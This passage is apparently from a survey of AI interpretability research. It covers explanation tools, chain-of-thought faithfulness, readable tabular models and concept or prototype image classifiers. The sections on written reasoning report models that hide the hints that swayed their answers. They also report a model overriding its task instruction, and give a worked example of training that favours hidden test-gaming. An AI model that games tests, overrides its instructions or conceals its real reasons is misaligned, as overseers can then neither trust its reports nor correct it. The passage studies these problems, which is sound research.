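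The tools often identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. One language-based tool stated a causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases where the edit changed the behaviour. For the coding error, a description of Gemma's activations might mention parameter names and numerical ranges, but a user would still have to guess that one caused the other.

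All three kinds of tool had previously helped auditors find planted faults. In one game, researchers trained a model to keep a secret word, and auditors found the word by looking for concepts that were active in the model but appeared nowhere in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues think this works because training a narrow quirk into a model leaves an anomaly in its activations. The cause of a natural fault is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing stands out. Success on planted faults therefore suggests that the tools could help detect deliberate tampering, but it is weaker evidence that they will explain ordinary errors.

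The investigations are among the best successes of post hoc analysis. They cost about $1 to $2 each and require no access to the network's internals. The renaming test checked a prediction about Gemma directly, as a lender can check a counterfactual explanation. The investigators' fuller explanations are less certain, and Karvonen and colleagues expect many to be partly wrong.

Rerunning a model can't settle some questions, such as whether it behaved well because it had recognised a safety test, even though it never mentioned one. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic has used interpretability tools on this question in its published assessments of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, mostly with warnings about how far to trust the results. Those warnings seem justified, because the tools have failed on questions with known answers.

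In at least one published case, such a tool helped developers trace a fault that had arisen naturally. A model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and a tool that describes activations in words correctly pointed to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues found that Opus could guess this cause from a description of the behaviour alone, so a good guess would have taken less effort than using the tool.

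### The reasoning that language models write

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. A user can read it as the model's explanation of its answer. Unlike the other explanations here, it can help the model work out the answer. But the model can also write down a reason that differs from the one that led to its answer.

To test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B only when it sees the hint, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1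 did so in 39 per cent.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hints least often, at 39.7 per cent, and a newer DeepSeek model most often, at 89.9 per cent. The kind of training and the model family predicted this rate better than model size did. Models acknowledged some kinds of hint much less than others, and when the hint was an answer suggested by the user, they acknowledged it only 53.9 per cent of the time.

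These percentages depend partly on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young had earlier classified the same 10,276 answers by three methods and got rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent is too large for the choice of method to explain. Using a keyword search, Young also found that models acknowledged hints about 87.5 per cent of the time in their reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the time in their final answers. He takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a user who sees only the final answer gets a much worse explanation.

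Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer yes again when someone swaps the rivers in the question, and give plausible reasons both times. Models trained to reason at length did better on these tests but were still not entirely faithful.

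Even reasoning that reveals why a model acted as it did can be hard to monitor. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) covers tasks in which models had to stick to a source text. In 65.1 per cent of its reasoning, a Claude Sonnet model gave grounds for overriding the task, for instance that the source was misinformation. When OpenAI's GPT-4o departed from the source, it mostly discussed other things, such as the structure of the document. Claude's reasoning is the better explanation because it shows why the model departed from the text. But someone who hadn't seen the original instruction might think Claude was just being responsible and miss the departure.

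### How training affects written reasoning

Written reasoning is most informative when the model can't reach the answer without it. A model that can't multiply two long numbers in one pass has to write down the intermediate results, and if those are wrong, its answer will probably be wrong too. But it can follow a hint without writing anything. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence for this pattern, and a finding that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Monitoring written reasoning may therefore be better at detecting complicated plans than simple biases.

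Developers can also make a model's written reasoning misleading by rewarding or penalising what appears in it. Suppose a coding model earns 1 point whenever its program passes a set of tests. It can solve the problem honestly 30 per cent of the time, or always pass by writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected results. The developer notices the cheating in the model's reasoning and deducts half a point whenever the reasoning mentions it. Honest work now earns 0.3 points on average, cheating that the reasoning mentions earns 0.5, and cheating that it omits earns 1, so training will favour hidden cheating. Without the deduction, both kinds of cheating would earn 1 point, so the model would gain nothing by hiding it, and the developer could use the reasoning to find and repair the faulty tests.

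Leaving a model's reasoning text alone doesn't guarantee that it will be informative. According to Young, when Anthropic's training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. Training that rewarded only correct answers made reasoning somewhat more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off.

Researchers can also train models to report the causes of their behaviour, using experimental results as the correct answers. Karvonen and colleagues describe an earlier method that raised performance by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 points on more general questions. They had more success training models to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change their own behaviour. The training also helped with kinds of prompt not used in training, and the models became about as good as Opus at these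 predictions. But a different model trained on the same records did equally well, so the training seems to have taught facts about the model's behaviour that an outsider could also learn. The researchers found no sign that the model was observing its own workings. When they trained models to give open-ended explanations, the results were mixed, and some explanations were confident, specific and wrong.

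### What a failed test rules out

When a method fails one of these tests, developers have good reason not to use it for the task the test represents. Someone looking for a bug in a network, for example, shouldn't rely on maps that stay the same when the weights are randomized. Passing is weaker evidence, because a map that changes with the weights may still point to the wrong pixels.

It is much harder to infer that later methods will fail. Korznikov and colleagues also ran a simpler version of their artificial test, in which all 3,200 features were equally common. On the same data, one type of autoencoder matched 3 of the features and another matched 99.9 per cent, so the first type did not fail because information was missing. Real networks may be different, and Karvonen and colleagues offer several explanations for their own negative result. Activations may not contain the link between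 cause and behaviour, in which case researchers would have to study the weights. Activations may also contain the link but current tools cannot find it, or the predictor may have used the tools badly. Only the first of these would be a lasting limit, and only for methods that read activations. Ruling out every future method would require a proof, and the known impossibility theorems cover narrower claims.

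Expert judgements also distinguish present results from future prospects. Chanin cites a 2025 report in which a Google DeepMind team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority after poor results on practical tasks. That decision was about how to use researchers' time, and a better version might still work. Barez and colleagues write that researchers have largely not tested the field's assumption that understanding a model makes it safer, but they regard the difficulties as "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". They also suggest that anyone making a claim about a feature should have to show that switching the feature off removes the behaviour, that switching it on produces the behaviour, and that neither changes much else. A hospital or court can't rely on methods that don't exist yet, but it could require this evidence from any company that claims to have such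 a method.

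## How accurate interpretable models are on tabular data

A hospital that can't trust explanations added after training can choose a model that people can read directly. How much accuracy it loses depends on the data. The best evidence comes from tabular data, where each row is a case and each column already has a meaning, such as age or number of past arrests. In several well-known cases, a readable model was as accurate as the opaque ones. On average across large benchmarks, though, opaque models are more accurate, and the gap between the best of them and readable models has grown since 2025.

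### Rule lists and points scores

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first one that applies. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, presented CORELS, the algorithm behind Rudin's free alternative to COMPAS. One of its lists predicts whether a defendant in Broward County will be charged with a new crime within two years:

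1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises this quantity:

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.005, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least half a per cent of the cases. The algorithm had about 122 conditions to choose from, which gives roughly 1.8 million ordered lists of three conditions and far more longer ones. It builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the lowest (best) score that any continuation could reach. If that is worse than the score of the best complete list so far, it drops every list that begins the same way. Once no lists are left to search, it has proved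 that no other list made from those conditions scores better on the training data. Older methods add whichever rule looks best at each step without revising earlier choices. When one of them does badly, it is unclear whether rule lists suit the problem poorly or the search missed a good one.

Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on 6,907 of the records ProPublica had used, in ten rounds, holding back a tenth of the records for testing each time. The lists' predictions were correct for 66.5 per cent of the held-back defendants on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points between rounds. COMPAS was correct for 66.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, if a score of 5 or more counts as predicting a new charge. The half-point difference is well within the variation between rounds. Eight other algorithms were about as accurate, including random forests, which combine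 the predictions of many decision trees.

CORELS had the advantage of learning from Broward County's own records, whereas experts designed COMPAS. Reducing the COMPAS score to a yes or no also discards some of its information. But the tie probably has more to do with the data than with the models. All of them were wrong about one defendant in three, and Angelino and colleagues think justice records don't yet support highly accurate predictions. If the records contain little information about who will reoffend, a complicated model can gain little accuracy over a simple one.

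Their results on New York police stops were more mixed. The task was to predict which people the police would find carrying a weapon. Logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, and two more complex methods correctly flagged more of the people carrying weapons than CORELS did, but also flagged more people who had none. Which model is better depends on how many needless searches a city will accept to find one more weapon.

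The lender's points score from earlier is a sparse scoring system, a short sum with whole-number points. Doctors have long built such scores by hand. The simplest way to build one from data is to fit a linear model and round its weights, but rounding can change who ranks as higher risk. Suppose three risk factors have weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Someone with the first two has a total of 0.8 and is at higher risk than someone with only the third. After rounding, the weights are 0, 0 and 1, and the order is reversed. Rudin and Berk Ustun's algorithm, RiskSLIM, instead searches for whole-number points between −10 and 10, with a penalty for each factor it uses. Before using RiskSLIM, one of their medical collaborators had spent months adding, dropping and rounding variables by hand.

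### Additive models

Points scores jump at thresholds, so an applicant who earns $1 more may gain 2 points. A generalised additive model gives each column a curve of its own and adds up the results:

g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + ... + fn(xn)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability that a patient dies. The constant b sets the starting point, and each f is a curve fitted to the data. The function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which it makes sense to add the terms. For a probability p, g is usually the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1.

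In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted such a model to the records of pneumonia patients. About one in ten had died, so b is about −2.2. The age curve is flat at −0.27 up to the age of 50 and climbs to +0.35 by 86. A fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. For an 86-year-old with that fever, if everything else about her contributes zero, the sum is:

−2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85

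probability of death = 1/(1 + e^0.85) = 0.30

A 40-year-old with the same fever gets −2.2 − 0.27 + 1 = −1.47, or a probability of 19 per cent. A doctor can see that the whole difference comes from age, and can look at the age curve and judge whether it is sensible. The fever adds 1 to both sums but raises the probabilities by different amounts, from 14 to 30 per cent for the older patient and from 8 to 19 per cent for the younger one.

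The model can also include terms for pairs of columns, which people can read as coloured grids. In this model, cancer was most dangerous for the youngest patients, while among patients without cancer the risk rose with age. The computer kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, bringing the model to 56 terms.

### What the pneumonia model changed

The pneumonia records came from a mid-1990s project to identify which patients hospitals could safely treat at home. Neural networks made the best predictions, but a program that learned readable rules exposed the misleading link between asthma and survival, which arose because patients with asthma received intensive care. The researchers could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have survived because they received more aggressive treatment,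 and a network might then recommend sending them home.

They therefore used logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too but let them change the weight by hand. On one of their datasets this cost a good deal of accuracy. The network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.)

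Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues found that additive models could avoid most of that loss in accuracy. They used another of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 columns. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, they had nearly 300,000 patients and 3,956 columns. Boosted trees, one of the opaque methods in the comparison, are long sums of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

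| Model | Readable form? | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The comparison does not include a neural network. In the 1990s, neural networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would put them roughly level with the additive model. Caruana and colleagues also helped develop the additive method, so they had reason to tune it well.

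The new model found the asthma pattern again. It also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk of death, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the cause was again earlier and more aggressive care. A doctor can delete any of these terms from the model or redraw its curve. The heart-rate curve also exposed a gap in the data, which contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had recorded all normal rates as zero.

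Deleting the asthma term would probably lower the model's AUC, because asthmatic patients in the old records did die less often. The corrected model would then score worse in a contest based on those records. The records also can't show how high the risk for asthmatic patients would be without intensive care, so a doctor who redraws the curve needs another source for that estimate.

### Loans and power cables

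In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a public contest using about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home. Entrants had to predict which applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. According to Rudin, the organisers told entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Her team entered a readable model instead and won a FICO award.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes the team's model, in which ten small additive models each estimate the risk from one part of an applicant's history, such as past delinquency, and a final sum combines the estimates. The team forced some of the curves to only rise or only fall, so that, for example, a longer credit history could never raise the predicted risk. The model's AUC was about 0.80. Neural networks, random forests and boosted trees performed much the same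 when they received columns cut into the same intervals, and every method did worse on the original numbers. A rival entry that used only a few short rules had a lower AUC, ignored most of each applicant's history, and gave a yes or no where a lender would want a probability.

*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), an earlier account of the entry, attributes the close results to the quality of the 23 columns, each of which was meaningful before training. One column is called "ExternalRiskEstimate". If the name is accurate, another risk model had already done part of the prediction, and a refused applicant could follow every step of the interpretable model without learning where that estimate came from.

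In the project on New York's power grid, Rudin's team had to make its own columns from sources such as free-text repair tickets and manhole inspections. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The team's most accurate models were sparse and used columns refined over several rounds. Rudin gives no figure for the gain from improving the data, so it is hard to say how much larger it was than the 1 per cent difference between algorithms.

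### Large benchmarks

Most of these results come from people who were promoting readable models, and a handful of datasets can't show how often such models do well. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting a quantity, the best methods were symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, and the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model descended from the one in the pneumonia study. Linear models were among the worst. For choosing between two categories, most methods' scores overlapped. An analyst who tries only linear regression may therefore overestimate how much accuracy they must give up for readability.

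Billa and colleagues did not include opaque models. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* by Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared additive models with common opaque ones. Billa and colleagues regard it as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off, but they criticise its narrow choice of datasets.

*TabArena* (2025) introduced a larger public contest that is less favourable to readable models. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), its organisers selected its 51 datasets from 1,053. Recent entrants include tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance, often on artificial tables. The user supplies a table of past cases and a new case, and the network predicts the new case's outcome without further training. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes one of the strongest of these models.

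The figures below come from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which lists results for 99 methods. Elo is a rating borrowed from chess. A lead of 400 points means a method should win on about ten datasets for each one it loses. The last column gives the average reduction in error from switching to whichever method was best on each dataset.

| Model | Kind | Elo | Error the best method would remove |
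|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | Additive | 1254 | 20.6% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1400 | 16.7% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1859 | 7.6% |

By these ratings, EBM should beat CatBoost on about 30 per cent of datasets and TabPFN-3.5 on about 3 per cent. It should also beat a random forest with default settings on about 81 per cent, so an opaque model isn't always more accurate than an interpretable one.

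The models differ less in error than in wins. Estimated roughly from the averages, EBM's error is 5 per cent higher than CatBoost's and 16 per cent higher than TabPFN-3.5's. If the error is 1 minus the AUC, that could mean an AUC of 0.843 for EBM, 0.850 for CatBoost and 0.865 for TabPFN-3.5. A bank with millions of borrowers would care about such a difference, but a hospital might reasonably accept an AUC 0.02 lower to have a model in which its doctors can find another problem like the asthma one.

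In the 2025 results, switching to the best method would have removed 14.4 per cent of EBM's error and 7.6 per cent of CatBoost's. Both now trail further behind, mainly because foundation models have improved. Foundation models are also quick to use. On the benchmark's 13 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a quantity, *TabPFN-3.5* reports about one second of training time per thousand rows, compared with 490 seconds for a tuned CatBoost. Before any of these networks existed, Rudin wrote that she had never met a high-stakes problem that required an opaque model. Her claim may still hold for predicting rearrest, where every method tied, but as a general rule for tabular data it is harder to defend than it was in 2018.

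Cheng and colleagues also tabulate results for a second benchmark, BeyondArena, which has 142 datasets, some of which test models on later periods or new groups of cases. It includes linear models but no EBM. On classification, the best method would remove 31 per cent of the linear models' error and 21 per cent of CatBoost's. The gap is wider on regression, at 24 per cent for linear models and 9 per cent for CatBoost. Based on the ratings, linear models should beat CatBoost on about 22 per cent of the classification datasets but only 10 per cent of the regression ones. On classification, linear models were nearly level with tuned random forests and finished near the top more often than the forests did.

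Additive models can fit curves that linear models can't, but they have trouble capturing interactions among many columns. For example, a drug might be dangerous only for patients who are old, have weak kidneys and take a second drug. A model with terms only for single columns and pairs can only approximate this. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on datasets dominated by such interactions, though they remain competitive on tabular data, particularly when the dataset is small.

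### What accuracy contests leave out

Published comparisons give no credit for better data, and they may favour complicated models in other ways too. Rudin suspects that they exaggerate the differences between algorithms, because journals prefer large gains and researchers put more effort into tuning their own method than its rivals. This is a fair criticism of many papers that introduce a new algorithm. It applies less to a shared benchmark in which the older methods are tuned too, and EBM still did worse there.

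In benchmarks, an additive model also counts as interpretable however many terms it has. The readmission model of Caruana and colleagues had 4,456. They accept that nobody would examine them all, and suggest sorting the terms by how much each contributes to one patient's risk. They write that often fewer than 100 matter for any one patient. For a patient whose predicted chance of readmission was 93 per cent, they show the six largest contributions, including 40 past stays in hospital and large doses of an antibiotic. These add up to about 1.5 points on the log-odds scale. Moving from the average risk of 9 per cent to 93 per cent takes nearly 5 points, so the six terms account for less than a third of the rise. The full sum still gives the model's exact prediction, which a surrogate only approximates, and a doctor can check any single term. But she can't keep the whole calculation in mind,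 as she could with CORELS's list.

Contestants also often average several models, and the EBM in the table above is such an average. A single tuned EBM, which has only one set of curves to read, has a slightly lower rating of 1220.

None of these results carries over to photographs or text. In a photograph, each column of data is the brightness of one pixel. An additive model might learn that a bright pixel at one position slightly favours the label "dog", but this would be useless for a photograph with the dog further to the left. An additive model of text could give each word a weight, but it would score "not good, just cheap" the same as "not cheap, just good". A developer could use a neural network to convert each photograph into columns such as "floppy ears" and "wet nose", then add up their values in a readable model. Anyone could check the sum, but the values would still come from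 an opaque network.

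## Image classifiers built from concepts and prototypes

Researchers have tried two main ways of making a neural network represent photographs in terms people can understand. A network with a concept bottleneck has a layer that predicts concepts people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and it computes its answer from those predictions. A prototype network compares parts of a photograph with patches of its training photographs. Both make the explanation part of the calculation, as Rudin recommends. She helped develop the best-known prototype network.

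### From image to concepts to label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, modified ordinary image networks by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and training each neuron to predict its concept. Their bird classifier predicts a value for each of 112 yes-or-no concepts from a photograph. A linear layer then scores each of 200 species using a weighted sum of those values.

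Training can minimise two kinds of error at once:

total error = error in the label + λ × sum of the errors in the concepts

In joint training, the developer trains the part that predicts concepts and the final part together. In sequential training, the developer trains the concept part first, then fixes it and trains the final part on its predictions. In independent training, a stricter version, the developer trains the final part on the true concept values that people recorded, although in use it will receive predicted ones.

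Koh and colleagues tested all three on 11,788 bird photographs and 36,369 knee X-rays. The X-ray model predicted arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space.

| Model | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
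| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also predicts concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions less accurate on the X-rays, probably because radiologists use those same ten concepts to assign the grade. On birds, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other two methods.

The last row is relevant to the DARPA managers' suggestion that training a system to explain itself can improve its performance. The network in that row was trained to predict the concepts but did not have to use them when choosing a label. It made fewer errors than the ordinary network on both tasks, though the extra concept labels may account for the gain.

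Koh and colleagues also used linear probes to look for the bird concepts in an ordinary network after training. The probes got 9.3 per cent of the concepts wrong, compared with about 3 per cent for the bottleneck models. In this fairly direct comparison, building concepts in worked much better than searching for them later.

A user can also correct a bottleneck model. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur, she can change the value for bone spurs and the model will recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted values with recorded ones. Correcting two concepts cut the error on X-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On bird images, the error fell substantially only after several groups of concepts were corrected. The independent models improved the most because their final part had learned from true values. No radiologist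 took part, and for the bird tests Koh and colleagues assumed that experts never make mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same features.

### What a wing value of 0.73 can hide

The final layer sees only the concept values, but a value can contain more than its name suggests. Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens using one concept, whether the wing is black. Both birds have black wings, so the true value is always 1 and the final layer can only guess. But the model outputs numbers between 0 and 1, and training might lead it to output about 0.73 for crows and 0.94 for ravens. Both round to 1, so anyone checking the concept will find it perfectly accurate. The final layer can then compute:

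score = 10 × (wing value − 0.85)

probability of raven = 1/(1 + e^(−score))

A crow with a wing value of 0.73 gets a score of −1.2, and the model correctly classifies it as a crow with 77 per cent probability. A user would read 0.73 as moderate confidence that the wing is black, but the value also encodes the species for the final layer, which is called concept leakage.

Joint training rewards a concept value of 0.73 because concept error has little weight in the total. Koh and colleagues set that weight, λ, to 0.01 for birds. If each error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, the value of 0.73 adds only 0.01 × 0.31, or about 0.003, to the total error, but it reduces the label error from 0.69, the error of a coin toss, to 0.26.

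Now a birdwatcher sees that the wing is black and sets the value to 1. The score rises to 1.5, and the model gives an 82 per cent chance that the crow is a raven, so her accurate correction has made the answer wrong. Koh and colleagues saw a mild version of this in a knee model trained with a very small λ, whose error rose slightly when they replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, measured how much information could leak by giving knee models only one concept each. For one of the ten concepts, a predictor that knew the true value had an error of 0.80, and the independent model did about as well, with 0.79. The jointly trained model's error was 0.44, almost as low as with all ten concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as this kind of surplus accuracy,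 beyond what the best possible predictor could achieve from the true concepts.

Training in sequence reduces leakage but doesn't always prevent it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a model to predict whether handwritten digits were odd or even from two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and a model using their true values would be right half the time. The sequentially trained model was right 69 per cent of the time. Its predicted probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how much the digit resembles one, and a 9 usually resembles a 4 more than a 0 does, so the probability still helps to distinguish odd digits from even ones.

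The most direct remedy is to round every value to 0 or 1 before it reaches the final layer, producing what researchers call hard concepts. The crow and the raven then both get a 1, so the model can again only guess which is which. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, hold that hard concepts trained independently can't leak, by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture much about an image. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million kinds of image, whatever the questions were. Rounding therefore works best when the list of concepts is short and people have checked each one for accuracy.

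Leakage is easy to miss because it usually doesn't reduce accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that even accurate concepts can leak. To detect leakage, developers have to run a separate test, such as the one with a single concept.

### Classifying by resemblance

Concept bottlenecks need people to label the concepts in every training image. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*, needs only the name of the species. An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 squares, with a list of numbers for each square. The model also learns ten prototypes for each species, which are lists of the same length. It measures the distance d between a prototype and each of the 49 squares, then converts the smallest distance into a similarity score:

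similarity = ln((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite. If ε is 0.0001, a close match with d² = 0.1 scores 2.4 and a poor one with d² = 2 scores 0.4. For each species, the final layer multiplies the scores by weights and adds up the results.

During training, the computer replaces each prototype with the numbers representing the most similar patch in a real photograph of that species, so the model can show the patch to its user. In one example, it matched a bird's head to a red-bellied woodpecker's head with a similarity score of 6.5, and its wing to a woodpecker's wing with a score of 4.4. These comparisons are part of the calculation that classifies the image, unlike a saliency map drawn after training.

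Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNets on six standard networks and compared each with the original network on the same bird photographs, cropped to the bird. ProtoPNet was up to 2.9 points more accurate on two of the networks and up to 3.5 points less accurate on the other four. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent, close to the best competing model's 85.4 per cent. On uncropped photographs, a combination reached 80.8 per cent, compared with 86.5 per cent for the best competing model. The combined models have three times as many prototypes as a single ProtoPNet, so their explanations are longer.

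### Matches that people don't see

The explanation works only if patches that the network treats as similar also look similar to a person. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that patches can be similar by one standard but not the other. After they altered pixels by amounts too small to see, ProtoPNet matched a prototype of a bird's head to another bird's stomach with a very high similarity score. It still identified the bird correctly, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

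That test required deliberate tampering, but the problem in their second test could arise by accident. They trained ProtoPNets after compressing the photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files. When they gave the models uncompressed photographs of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although people could hardly tell the versions apart. The models had learned to rely partly on traces of the compression, and their explanations did not reveal this. A hospital could have the same problem if most of its scans of one disease came from one machine. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images made the matches more robust but reduced accuracy.

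Studies with people found that the mismatch is common on ordinary photographs too. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked participants to rate the matches made by ProtoPNet and by ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. Their ratings differed clearly from the models' similarity scores. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) compared six prototype methods on birds, cars and animals. People judged ProtoPNet's prototype and the matching patch to be conceptually close in 40.4 per cent of cases. The best method, TesNet, reached 43.0 per cent, even though people found 95 per cent of its prototypes acceptable on their own.

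Yet people in the same study could predict ProtoPNet's answer 96 per cent of the time from its ten strongest matches. They were told each prototype's class and the model's confidence in each match, so they could estimate the total without agreeing that the patches looked alike. They also saw only cases in which those ten matches were enough to reproduce the model's answer. The high score is good evidence that people can follow the final sum, but no evidence that they understand the similarities that go into it.

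Researchers have since tried to make prototypes clearer. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 papers, describes models that share prototypes between classes, remove duplicates or show several patches for each prototype. One recent model separates colour from other features, because a user shown a matched wing can't tell whether the match is in colour, shape or texture. Elhadri and colleagues conclude that the gap between how models measure similarity and how people judge it remains unresolved, and that prototype models are not yet widely adopted.

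ProtoPool shares 202 prototypes between all the bird species, where ProtoPNet has 2,000, but this didn't make its explanations shorter, because each decision depended on more of the set. When Davoodi and colleagues kept only the ten strongest matches for each photograph, just 12 per cent of ProtoPool's decisions stayed the same.

### Adding what the concepts leave out

Rounding concept values removes hidden information but often lowers accuracy, because the named concepts rarely cover everything relevant. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no concept that doctors read from a biopsy records this. A leaky model may encode evidence of spread in the value of a concept such as tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade could then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated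 to the grade.

One response is to add a side channel, a set of unnamed neurons that pass extra information straight to the final layer. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on a small artificial task, but the extra neuron didn't reliably learn the missing concept, and the named concepts still leaked. Another drawback, which Koh and colleagues had already pointed out, is that the side channel may already carry information about a concept the user wants to correct.

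*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary and that developers should control it. In one experiment using only 22 of the bird concepts, a model designed not to leak identified 47.6 per cent of the birds, while a model with 500 unnamed neurons alongside the 22 named ones identified 73.3 per cent. Training for the second model also penalised label errors that remained after all the named concepts were set to their true values. With this penalty, correcting the concepts improved the model's answers. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species were the same as in the model that didn't leak.

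The extra term seems to improve on earlier side channels, since without it only 2.0 of the five largest weights matched. But the gain of about 26 points came through neurons that nobody can interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga says a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than an equally partial one from an inaccurate model, but the two explanations aren't equally partial. The last step of a model that uses only its named concepts can be explained completely, even when its answer is wrong. Users of the more accurate model can't tell whether the named concepts determined the answer in a particular case.

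Another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments suggests that a model's response to corrected concept values is a weak test of whether people can read the concepts from its neurons. An ordinary network that was not trained to predict the concepts learned to respond usefully when someone set 22 of its neurons to the true concept values. Without that intervention, those neurons predicted the concepts only moderately well, with an average AUC of 0.81, compared with about 0.94 for the models trained on concepts.

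Concept embedding models instead give each concept a list of numbers, which leaves much more room for hidden information. They often match the accuracy of ordinary networks, but Parisini and colleagues conclude that they favour accuracy over interpretability. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also suggests that they may be less interpretable than the original design.

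Even a good leakage score needs checking. On a scale where 0 means no leakage from the label into the concepts, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives an ordinary concept bottleneck a score of 0.052, an embedding model 0.098 and an energy-based model 0.002. The energy-based model scored best because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its predictions don't rely on extra label information in the concepts.

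### Concepts named by a language model

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so some developers use a language model to list useful concepts. They then use CLIP, a network trained on images and text, to score how well each photograph matches each concept. The final layer receives these scores as continuous values, which makes leakage possible.

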